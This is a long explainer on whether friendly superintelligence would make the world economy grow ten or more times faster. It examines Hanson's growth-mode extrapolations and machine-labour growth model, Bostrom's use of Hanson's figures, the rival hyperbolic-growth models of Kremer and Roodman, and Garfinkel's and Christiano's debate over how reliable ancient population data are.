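# Whether friendly superintelligence would make the economy grow ten times faster

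## What do Hanson and Bostrom claim about growth after superintelligence?

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of what an economy produces. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Since the late 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, has argued that machines able to do human work could raise that rate tenfold or much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, used some of Hanson's numbers in a widely read book. Some economists doubt that growth could speed up so much, because a few slow steps might hold back the rest. Physicists and sustainability scientists ask where such an economy would put its waste heat and find its materials. The short form of the claim, that friendly superintelligence would make the economy grow ten times faster, comes from a critic, and neither Hanson nor Bostrom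 put it quite that way.

### The terms

Economists measure the size of the world economy by gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that multiplying the number of people by their average income gives the same figure. So GWP can double because the population doubles or because average income does. The quantity of physical goods need not double, because GWP also doubles if factories make the same number of phones and each is worth twice as much.

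A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, the time the economy takes to become twice as large. If the economy grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time T in years is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.69. Some models use a continuous rate r instead, with growth compounding at every instant, and then T = ln 2 / r. At 3% the two formulas give nearly the same answer. At 45% they differ by about four months, which matters because Hanson's best-known figure is a continuous rate.

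| Growth rate | Doubling time | Size after one year | Time to grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | 1.03 times | 467 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 1.3 times | 53 years |
| 45%, continuous | 18 months | 1.57 times | 31 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | 2 weeks | 67 million times | 9 months |

Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth of at least 30% a year, ten times the rate of the past century. The threshold is a round number with no special significance in economic theory, but growth that fast would mean a very different world. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. Davidson calculates that at ten times the pace, this would have taken seven years.

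Wikipedia quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". "Friendly" describes its goals. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) traces this usage to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky; writers after him have mostly considered two cases, a first superintelligence whose programmed goals make it friendly to people and one whose goals make it hostile. Researchers now more often call the friendly kind "aligned", meaning that its goals fit human interests.

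### From ten times faster to several hundred

Hanson's lowest figure comes from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper that later writers usually date to 2001. Hanson took a standard textbook growth model and added machines intelligent enough to substitute for workers. The machines raise the model economy's growth rate from 4.3% a year to 45%, and shorten its doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. Hanson called his inputs conservative, and summed up the result as growth rates rising "by an order of magnitude or more", meaning at least tenfold.

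The much larger figures are extrapolated instead from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided the past into three growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at one steady rate. These were hunting, farming and industry. He calculated that if a fourth mode outpaced industry by as much as the earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

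Ten years later Hanson presented the argument to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that if the next transition followed the pattern of the last two, growth would speed up between 60- and 250-fold, and an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in somewhere from a week to a month. Those ranges don't quite match, since 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is three weeks. They fit better with a starting point of 6.3 years, which Hanson had estimated in 1998 as the doubling time of the industrial mode once it fully takes over from farming. He probably derived the week and the month from that figure.

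In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) repeated Hanson's doubling times for the economy of 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farmers and 6.3 years for industry. He observed that another speedup of similar size would make the world economy double about every two weeks. By comparison, he noted that if growth continued at the pace of the past fifty years, the world would be about 34 times richer by 2100. An economy doubling every two weeks would grow that much in about ten weeks.

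In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagined an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, and estimated that it might double every few weeks. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) wrote that growth rates would rise dramatically, "plausibly by several orders of magnitude", but gave no doubling time.

Each author assumes a different current growth rate, so the published speed-ups are hard to compare. The table below shows them all relative to 3% growth.

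| Source | Doubling time claimed | Multiple of 3% growth | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, growth model | 18 months | about 15 (10 from the model's own starting rate) | Machines can substitute for human labour |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | a week to a month | about 280 to 1,200 | The next transition resembles the last two |
| Bostrom, 2014 | about two weeks | about 600 | A third transition matches the last two |
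| Hanson, 2016 | a few weeks | about 400, at three weeks | Brain emulations become cheap |
| Bostrom and colleagues, 2016 | none given | hundreds or thousands | Superintelligence arrives |

So "ten times faster" is the bottom of the range. The top is several hundred times faster, or more than a thousand if we take Hanson's figure of one week literally.

These five entries are also not fully independent. Bostrom's two-week doubling time comes from Hanson's calculation, and Bostrom and colleagues cite a chapter of Hanson's *The Age of Em* for "several orders of magnitude". The high end of the range therefore rests almost entirely on Hanson's work, and every doubling time of weeks in this group depends on it. Hanson based his estimate for the em economy on both the historical trend and the time that today's factories would need to duplicate their own mass.

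### What the authors predict and what they only suppose

Hanson comes closest to a prediction. He told readers of IEEE Spectrum that he expected the economy to have gone through a change more dramatic than the agricultural or industrial revolution by their grandchildren's time. He discussed the size of that change only in conditional terms, adding that it would be foolish to expect every past pattern to continue and also foolish to ignore the patterns. In his growth-model paper, he cited a median projection, with large uncertainties, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but that date has passed without such a jump in growth.

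Bostrom was more guarded. He gave the two-week doubling time on the second page of *Superintelligence* as background, not as a forecast. On the page before, he said he did not place much weight on the growth pattern behind the figure. He wrote that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously need not rely on curve-fitting or on extrapolating past growth.

Bostrom and colleagues go further in their 2016 policy paper. They say they will not argue that superintelligence is plausible or probable, and ask readers to treat its arrival this century, along with "other auxiliary claims about what this implies", as assumptions that define a scenario. The leap in growth looks like one of those auxiliary claims. It is also partly true by definition, because they define superintelligence as AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and can bring about revolutionary economic advances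 on timescales far shorter than today's. Bostrom's earlier definition mentions only cognitive performance, so it leaves open whether superintelligence would transform the economy quickly.

Hanson's case for rapid growth requires less capable machines than the word superintelligence suggests. His growth model needs machines that can take over human jobs at a falling price, and it has no variable for how clever they are beyond that. In 2008 he wrote that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as people do would seem to be enough for very rapid growth, however quickly or slowly machine intelligence itself improved. His ems are an even clearer example, since each has the mental habits and style of the person whose brain it copies. Bostrom and colleagues do write about superintelligence, but they too begin with cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including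 scientific research.

Hanson also did not assume that the machines would be friendly. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he accepted that they might be conscious, have wills of their own, and be selfish or even malevolent. He thought that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people, but this is a view about trade and law that his growth calculation does not use.

### Pueyo's summary of the claim

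Salvador Pueyo linked these works to friendly superintelligence in a journal issue on technology and degrowth, the view that rich economies should plan to use less energy and material and stop pursuing growth. He wanted to show that superintelligence could do great harm in a market economy even after engineers had aligned it. He described the optimistic view he was going to attack, writing that the benefits people imagine from friendly superintelligence would take the economic form of growth "at an order of magnitude above the traditional ones or more". For this claim he cited Hanson's growth model, Hanson's 2008 article and Bostrom's 2014 book.

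Pueyo's claim is fair, even careful, about the number. The wording is close to Hanson's abstract, and "or more" leaves room for an economy that doubles in weeks. The claim also fairly describes the mood among people who hope for friendly superintelligence, who tend to expect enormous wealth from it. Bostrom and colleagues would have been a better citation than any of the three Pueyo chose, since they connect superintelligence, a very high ceiling for growth and better lives for people after what they call a positive AI transition.

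The sentence misrepresents what Hanson and Bostrom argued. It replaces Hanson's human-level machines with superintelligences. It also implies that fast growth depends on getting the machines' goals right, but in Hanson's work growth comes from cheap substitutes for labour, whatever their goals. Finally, it leaves out the condition Bostrom attached to his two-week doubling time.

Later work suggests that explosive growth and AI alignment are only loosely connected. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast interview about artificial general intelligence, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect the economy to double every year or two, which is close to Hanson's growth model. But they reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design ever smarter machines, and think the whole "alignment" framing is wrong. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), a study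 for the research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma assumed that engineers had solved safety and alignment and that AI agents could replace human workers completely. He then ran many simulations of the years to 2045. Growth averaged 4 to 6% a year, which is ordinary for a fast-developing country, and only the upper tail of the results showed something like explosive growth.

### Peak rate, duration and welfare

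Much of the confusion about these claims comes from mixing up three questions: how fast the economy could grow at its peak, how long it could sustain that rate, and whether people would be better off. The figures above are all about peak growth.

Hanson expects the fast growth to be brief. Even a "slow" next mode that doubled the economy every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, more than he counts for any earlier growth mode, would be over in forty years, and he thought it very likely that growth would run into fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. He expects the em economy to last a year or two, and in a talk on the same book he described it doubling every month for that long, until "something else would happen". Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe a surprisingly high ceiling and a fast climb up to it, which also implies that growth would end. A higher peak growth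 rate tends to mean a shorter period of growth here. Three months of doubling every two weeks would make the economy about 90 times larger, as much as 3% growth achieves in a century and a half, and after that growth could stop.

The third question can't be answered from the growth rate alone. Davidson says that whether explosive growth would be good depends on its effects on human welfare and the planet. Hanson wrote in 2008 that if machines took over every task, wages would fall too low for most people to live on, while the owners of land and of machine-building firms would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. The number of machines would grow even faster, so wealth per machine would fall. If those machines count as people, the average person in Hanson's scenario would get poorer while GWP grew rapidly.

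In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases his case for superintelligence on benefits other than economic growth. If the transition goes well, heeexpects cures for disease, the reversal of ageing and protection against global threats. GWP is a poor measure of these benefits because it counts what people pay for a cure but leaves out most of what the extra years of life are worth to them.

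## Does economic history suggest another jump in the growth rate?

Estimates that the economy could double in weeks come mostly from one curve-fitting exercise. In his growth-modes paper, Hanson fitted equations to two million years of estimated world output and extended the pattern to one more jump in the growth rate. Other researchers see one continuous acceleration in the same history, and some think the ancient figures are too poor to support either view.

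### How Hanson fitted the growth modes

Nobody measured world output until the last century or two, so economists estimate earlier output from population. Before industry, most people lived near subsistence, so population is a fair guide to output. The economic historian Brad De Long used this approach to build a series going back to one million BC, with a simple rule linking income per head to population growth. Hanson replaced De Long's three oldest population figures with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people around two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points.

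He first modelled output as a sum of exponentials:

output = A₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term is one growth mode, with its own doubling time T and starting size A. A fast mode can begin far too small to notice, overtake the slower ones after thousands of years, and then determine the whole economy's growth rate. Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious era. Hanson thought it appeared only because a plain sum of terms makes the industrial revolution too abrupt.

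So he replaced the sum with a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) formula, which economists normally use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode and y is the new one. If a is 1, the formula is the plain sum. If a is much larger, the total depends almost entirely on the larger mode, and the new one takes over abruptly. If a is close to zero, each mode makes the other more productive and the changeover is slow. Hanson estimated a from the data and got 2.4 for the shift from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the shift from farming to industry. He found these values plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farms with technology.

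| | Four exponentials | CES, three exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting doubles every | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming doubles every | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode doubles every | 58 years | – |
| Industry doubles every | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The 6.3-year doubling time, which people later divided by 144 or 246, is itself a projection. It implies growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never come close to sustaining. In the CES fit, industry's contribution overtakes that of the older part of the economy only in 2020, and the older part holds back total growth until well after that.

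### From past jumps to a two-week doubling time

The economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and, in the CES fit, every 6.3 years under industry. Farming therefore grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. If the next mode outpaces industry by the same factors, the economy will double every 1.3 weeks (using 246) or every 2.3 weeks (using 144).

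Hanson also compared the hunting economy with the earlier growth of animal brains. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy doubled about 150 times as fast. If the next economy outpaced industry by the same factor, it would double every 2.1 weeks. He called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision disappears if we do the same sums with the four-exponential fit.

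| Earlier speed-up | Factor | Implied next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| CES: brains to hunting | about 150 | 2.1 weeks |
| CES: hunting to farming | 246 | 1.3 weeks |
| CES: farming to industry | 144 | 2.3 weeks |
| Four exponentials: brains to hunting | about 150 | 0.1 years |
| Four exponentials: hunting to farming | about 270 | 0.05 years |
| Four exponentials: farming to unnamed mode | about 15 | 1 year |
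| Four exponentials: unnamed mode to industry | about 4 | 4 years |

The two equations have the same number of adjustable parameters and match the past almost equally well, yet the doubling times they allow range from nine days to four years. A four-year doubling time is growth of 19% a year, which isn't explosive by Davidson's definition. Most of the gap comes from whether the equation treats the industrial revolution as one enormous jump or two moderate ones.

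Hanson preferred the CES version, but it did worse in the paper's one forecasting test. He refitted both equations using only data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much the economy would grow by 2000. The four exponentials gave a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. The CES version gave only 22, because it dated the transition to industry to around 2060. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, from 6.3 to 6.4 years, and Hanson concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates. That seems a fair reading of the test, but nobody has yet observed the 6.3-year doubling time.

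Bostrom used only the CES figures. He noted that the present economy is a mixture of farming and industrial modes in Hanson's model, but he left out the fit that allows a four-year doubling time. He wrote that people impressed by the growth curves may find it hard to imagine an economy doubling in weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than ours. That is an argument from rapid growth to superintelligence, so it can't also serve as evidence that superintelligence would cause rapid growth.

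### One accelerating curve instead of separate modes

The main rival to Hanson's account has no modes at all. Suppose the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, y:

growth rate = s · y^B

where s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and the solution is

y = (s · B · (t_c − t))^(−1/B)

which becomes infinite at the date t_c. This is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last (half as long, if B is 1), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years.

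In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and jokingly predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, the economist David Roodman observed that the prediction looked no more likely as 2026 approached, because population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fallen by half.

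In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory to explain the curve. He argued that more people have more ideas, that everyone can use a good idea at the same time, and that better technology feeds more people. Kremer tested this theory on population estimates going back a million years and estimated B at 1.22.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to GWP. He used a type of equation from finance in which random shocks hit growth at every instant and carry forward, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. (The 2020 study was posted as a preprint in May 2026, with no newer data.) Using GWP since 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, an economy ten times larger grows about three and a half times as fast. When the model starts from actual output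 in 2019, its median date for infinite GWP is 2047, and the chance that the explosion never comes is about 1 in 10^69.

Roodman doesn't believe the predicted infinity, which would violate the laws of physics. Inventions take time to spread, so he expects at most a very large number. When he added a natural resource that growth uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look. His results also depend heavily on chance. In the Open Philanthropy essay, he simulated twenty histories starting in 10,000 BC. Growth exploded by 3000 BC in one of them, but in others it still had not by AD 5000.

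Hanson reported an average error of 1.7% for his CES curve, against 10% for the best hyperbola. But his curve has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three, so some of that advantage was guaranteed. Roodman's own model provides a better test. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated futures. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he had included the growth leading up to those years. So the industrial revolution looks like a break in the trend even in a model that doesn't allow for breaks, which supports Hanson's reading.

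Roodman replies with the good objection that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, means industry already existed in miniature among our ancestors two million years ago and only needed time to become visible. The equation depends only on the date, so the state of the economy does not help bring on the next mode.

Separate modes don't avoid infinity either. In the forum discussion of Garfinkel's essay, described below, Roodman pointed out that Hanson stopped after one extrapolation. If Hanson's ratios continue, the two-week mode lasts about four months and is followed by an economy that doubles every couple of hours. A few more extrapolations lead back to a singularity.

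### How good are the ancient numbers?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had long studied premodern growth as a hobby, criticized the data behind these claims and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel thought a one-off transition explained this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend did.

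He was criticizing Kremer, but the criticism also applies to Hanson. As Hanson acknowledges, De Long followed Kremer in using a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the years back to 10,000 BC. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The evidence for the hunting era is even weaker. The 224,000-year doubling time depends on the two early population figures, the estimate for 10,000 BC, and an assumption of steady growth between them. The genetic research behind that assumption showed only that steady growth could not be ruled out. If the population stayed flat for a million years and then rose, there was no hunting mode, and the factor of 246 is meaningless.

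The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel, and their exchange considerably narrowed the dispute. Christiano used a simple calculation to argue that growth sped up at some point before industrialization. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BC would have raised it 13,000-fold by AD 1, but the usual population estimates imply less than a hundredfold. If the estimate for AD 1 is too low by a third, however, output may only have doubled by 1500, and the same calculation then gives about a hundredfold. The evidence for acceleration between the agricultural and industrial revolutions therefore depends heavily on one guess about the population in AD 1, which Christiano accepted could easily be wrong.

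Garfinkel also fitted the hyperbolic equation to population before 1700. He estimated B at between −0.2 and 0.5, so he couldn't reject exponential growth. Roodman answered that an eventual explosion needs only a B above zero, and that Garfinkel had spent much of his effort arguing against a B of 1. Both points hold, since the range is too low for Kremer's 1.22 but mostly above zero. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because the data were so bad, and Roodman conceded that fancy mathematics might not be better than verbal argument here.

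They disagreed more about which view to start from when the data are so inconclusive. Christiano preferred continuous acceleration because it is simpler, and because three exponentials fit the comparatively good data after 1500 very badly. Garfinkel replied that nobody should expect neat exponentials during a transition, particularly when potatoes and maize from the Americas were raising populations across the Old World. He also thought foraging, farming and industrial societies were too different for one equation with fixed constants to describe. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had relied on the acceleration story in his own writing, took a middle position in *A note on historical economic growth*, calling the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

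Archaeology might eventually settle some of this. Garfinkel collected studies that use radiocarbon-dated remains as a proxy for population, and several show a separate burst of growth in each region around the start of intensive farming. Roodman liked this part of the essay best. Christiano distrusted the method because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, and Garfinkel gave it about a one in three chance of being worthless for this question. Hanson's blog post *Testing My Growth Model* cited early stone-tipped spears and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan as signs that farming built up gradually, as his model predicted. That claim is odd because in his own CES fit the change to farming was the sharp one.

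How suddenly growth changed in the past bears on how much warning people would get next time. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks for times when world output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times that number. It finds one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The industrial revolution doesn't qualify, since slower doublings led up to it. The data again come mostly from De Long.

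### Growth has stopped accelerating

Recent figures are far more reliable than ancient ones, and they fit neither model well. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano listed how long the world economy took to double. The doubling that ended in 1765 took about 200 years, and the one that ended in 1860 took 100. The next two took 40 years each, the one after that took 20, and the fastest took 15, from 1960 to 1975. The following doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer still. Hanson had already written in IEEE Spectrum that growth from 1950 to 2003 was fairly steady and gave little support to the idea that it was still speeding up.

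In Hanson's CES fit, the growth rate at the handover is the average of the old and new modes, so the world economy should have been growing at about 5.5% a year in 2020. In Roodman's data, it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. A smooth hyperbola with a B of 0.55 and an end date of 2047 fits much worse, since it implies growth of about 9% in 2026 and 30% by around 2040. Roodman noticed this problem too, as the four most recent values in his series all fall low in the range his model predicts. Hanson's four-exponential fit comes closest of the three, with a 15-year doubling time and growth of 4.7% a year. It is also the one that allows a next doubling time as long as four years.

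The demographic transition, when richer families began to have fewer children, is a good explanation for the slowdown. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses it to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though growth in gross world product accelerated over the past 10,000 years. Before the transition, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas. Open Philanthropy dates the break in that loop to about 1880. On this account, extrapolating a curve fitted to the whole period is a mistake unless something else takes over the role population played in the loop.

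### Hanson's dates against events

Hanson got his dates by assuming that each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Depending on the fit and on what he counted, this gave ten possible dates for the next transition, from 1963 to 2162. Three of them (1963, 1976 and 1996) had already passed when he wrote. The next is 2032, and five of the rest fall between 2066 and 2120. His 2008 article gives a narrower range, with a transition "already overdue" by one count and due by about 2075 by another.

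Hanson's other forecasts from the same years differ just as much. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message he posted in June 1998, suggested a faster growth mode within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), published the same month, used a different model, based on the supply of investment. In that paper, historical trends pointed to a change in roughly a century and a half.

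The only forecast in Hanson's papers that has clearly failed is the median projection for 2025 he cited in his growth-model paper, which would have meant growth of at least 41% a year. His growth-modes paper includes a related date that doesn't come from the curves. Hanson reported that several observers expected computers to replace most human labour once a desktop machine matched the brain's raw computing power, roughly in the mid-2020s.

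The growth-mode forecast itself is still open and will be for a long time. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson restated it as a prediction that within "a century or so" the economy would shift, over five years, to doubling every month or faster. One commenter complained that if the jump came in 2130, Hanson would be right but most of his readers would be dead. In the May 2000 version of the growth-mode paper, Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear. I think the December wording better describes what 54 data points can show.

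### Two jumps and no agreed cause

Even if we accept Hanson's modes, the estimated chance of another jump depends on whether we measure time in years or in doublings of the economy. Two jumps in two million years make the chance of another in any given century about 1 in 10,000. Hanson's 2008 figures give nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten under industry, so there were two jumps in 26 doublings. A century of 3% growth contains about four doublings, which puts the chance of a jump at a little over one in four. With only two jumps to count, anything from about 4% to 70% would be statistically compatible with the record in doublings.

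Christiano argues for judging when to expect another acceleration by the current growth rate, because that rate seems to set the timescale on which accelerations arrive. He concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from the whole historical record, but that is still very different from assuming that the future will look like the last fifty years.

Knowing what caused the earlier jumps would help us choose between the clocks, but economists don't agree on the cause. Christiano accepts a simple explanation for farming. Total food is the food people find plus the food they grow, and once the second part is large, its faster growth drives the total. For industry, he thinks there are too many explanations. Garfinkel summarised one from the economic historian Robert Allen, in which growing trade pushed up English wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth inventing. If something like that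 is right, the industrial revolution depended on local luck, and it's hard to see why we should use its 144-fold speed-up to predict the size of the next one.

Hanson himself suggested that a new growth mode might need an economy of some minimum size before it can start. He also suggested that a network of specialists who share knowledge might have made industrial growth possible. The growth of scientific journals fits the second idea, since their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double, but he called the evidence for it weak.

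A contributor to the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* suggests that simply extrapolating from the long record of economic growth gives only a weak reason to expect transformative growth within a century, but that the record also helps show whether population and technology drive each other upward. Economists' models of growth under AI rely on that same feedback, with machines in place of the children people no longer have.

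## How would machines that replace workers speed up growth?

Investors can pay for more machines at any time, but a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate, and parents don't have more children just because firms are short of staff. If machines could do the same work, factories could supply labour, and it would get cheaper as fast as computers do. In Hanson's growth model, which takes only a few lines of algebra, this speeds up growth tenfold. Nearly all of the speed-up comes from the rate at which computer prices fall.

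### Building the growth equation

Hanson's starting point, the Solow-Swan model, describes how investment makes economies grow. Output Y depends on a general level of technology A and on three inputs:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, including factories, roads and people's education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, 1% more labour gives about 0.25% more output.

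He then wrote labour as L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to do human jobs. One more machine worker adds the same amount of labour as one more person. In the formula, ordinary computers multiply labour instead of adding to it, so more of them make each worker more productive.

People can consume output or turn it into capital. One unit of output buys one unit of K, while a computer or a machine worker costs P units of output. P falls steadily.

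Investors put their money wherever it earns most until every kind of capital offers the same return, the interest rate. A computer has to earn more than a building of the same price because it loses value as newer computers get cheaper. If the interest rate is 5% and computer prices fall by 35% a year, a $10,000 computer must earn about $4,000 a year to be worth buying.

This rule settles how fast each input grows. Hanson assumed that the interest rate stays constant while growth is steady, which means that ordinary capital grows at the same rate as output, g. The stock of computers grows faster, at g + p, where p is the rate at which their price falls, because the same spending buys more of them each year. Human labour grows only as fast as the population, at rate n. If technology improves at rate a, output grows at the sum of these rates, each weighted by its exponent:

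g = a + αn + βg + γ(g + p)

Collecting the g terms gives

g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

That equation describes an economy in which machine workers still cost more than people, so nobody buys any. Once P has fallen far enough, investors start buying them, and machines soon do almost all the work. Labour then grows as fast as the stock of computers, at g + p, and the equation becomes

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

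Population growth has dropped out.

### From 4.3% to 45%

Hanson chose exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers. The figure for labour looks low because he counted skills as capital. He assumed that the population grows by 1.5% a year, technology grows by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of 34.7% a year.

| | Before machine workers | After |
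|---|---|---|
| Better technology | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| More people | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.4 | 0 |
| Cheaper computers | 0.02 × 34.7 = 0.7 | 0.27 × 34.7 = 9.4 |
| Sum, % a year | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Divided by | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth rate | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

The sum rises fivefold, entirely because falling computer prices affect 27% of production once machines replace workers, up from 2%. Dividing by 0.23 instead of 0.48 then doubles the result. The divisor is the share of production that does not respond to investment. It shrinks when investors can buy labour, because they can then use extra output to buy more of everything that produces it, including labour.

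If computer prices stayed flat, the same two equations would give growth of 2.9% before machine workers and 4.3% after. So in this model, replacing people with machines speeds up growth by only about half, unless the machines also keep getting cheaper.

In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson gave three reasons for the speed-up. First, factories could make capable machines in much less time than it takes to raise and educate a person, which he thought could easily double or quadruple growth rates. Second, the cost of workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing. Third, a faster-growing economy would use and develop more computers, so computers would improve faster. The growth model supports the second reason most strongly. It supports the first less than he suggested, and its basic version leaves out the third.

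### What happens to wages

In Hanson's model, wages rise with output per person until machine workers arrive, as they have since the industrial revolution. After that, no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so wages fall with computer prices, halving every two years. A $50,000 salary would fall to less than $1,600 after ten years.

Output per worker falls just as fast, because the number of workers, nearly all of them machines, more than doubles every year while output grows by only about 50%.

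The fall in wages in Hanson's model is one of the less secure results. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a similar rule, that a worker's pay settles at the value of the computing needed to replace them. In his model, wages stop growing with the economy and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, but average pay ends up higher than it was before the machines. The results differ because of what happens to the value of computing. Restrepo's economy uses only computing and human skill, so in the long run each extra unit of computing adds the same amount of output. In Hanson's model, computers have diminishing returns, so the value of each one keeps falling, and wages fall too.

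Wages can also rise instead of collapsing in Hanson's own variations. If some rich people insist on human waiters or musicians, and jobs that only humans can do keep 5% of production, the economy grows by 31% a year and doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Wages then rise with output, by nearly 30% a year per worker. But the share has to stay at 5% while everything else gets cheaper, and Hanson offers no evidence about whether it would.

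He also let people choose their working hours, which leaves the steady growth rate unchanged. They work less once wages become negligible.

### One job at a time

In the basic model, machines go from doing no human jobs to being equally good at all of them. Hanson's more realistic version ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Machines do every job where that advantage is below a certain point, and humans do the rest. As computers get cheaper, that point rises and machines take over more jobs.

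The growth equation keeps the same form, but the exponents for human and machine labour now change smoothly. It also gains two terms. One can slow growth while machines still do few jobs, and the other speeds it up when machines do nearly all of them.

The change is gradual but still fast. Hanson imagined that the human advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the line as in the job one-quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75% in four years. His equations also imply that wages fall by about a quarter in that time, although output per person more than doubles.

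The pace depends on how much people's advantage over machines varies from task to task. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compared tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. If the land slopes steeply, each rise in the water floods only a few more tasks, but a wide plateau just above the waterline would flood almost at once. He expected a plateau if the cheapest intelligent machines were copies of human brains, since these would be about as good as people at most tasks. It is less clear that other kinds of AI would produce one, because their strengths differ so much from ours.

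Wages also depend on how fast people save. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a later model of step-by-step automation, wages can keep growing indefinitely if automation is slow enough relative to the build-up of capital. Faster automation raises wage growth at first, then lowers it. If automation is too fast relative to saving, wages collapse and then stay flat. In Hanson's model, wages can also keep growing, but only if there are always some jobs at which humans are far enough ahead of machines.

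As a further check, he separated hardware from software and physical capital from education. The results on wages and the number of machines still held.

### When growth speeds itself up

The basic model holds the rates of technical progress fixed, even when the economy is growing ten times faster. Hanson also tried a version with learning by doing, where producers get better at making something as they make more of it. In that version, general technology improves with the economy's total output so far, and computers get cheaper as their makers gain experience.

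He set the learning rates so that the economy doubles every 16 years before machines start replacing workers. Moving less than 1% of production from humans to machines then cuts the doubling time to 13 months, compared with 14 years in the basic model. If machines take over slightly more, the equation has no steady solution and growth keeps accelerating.

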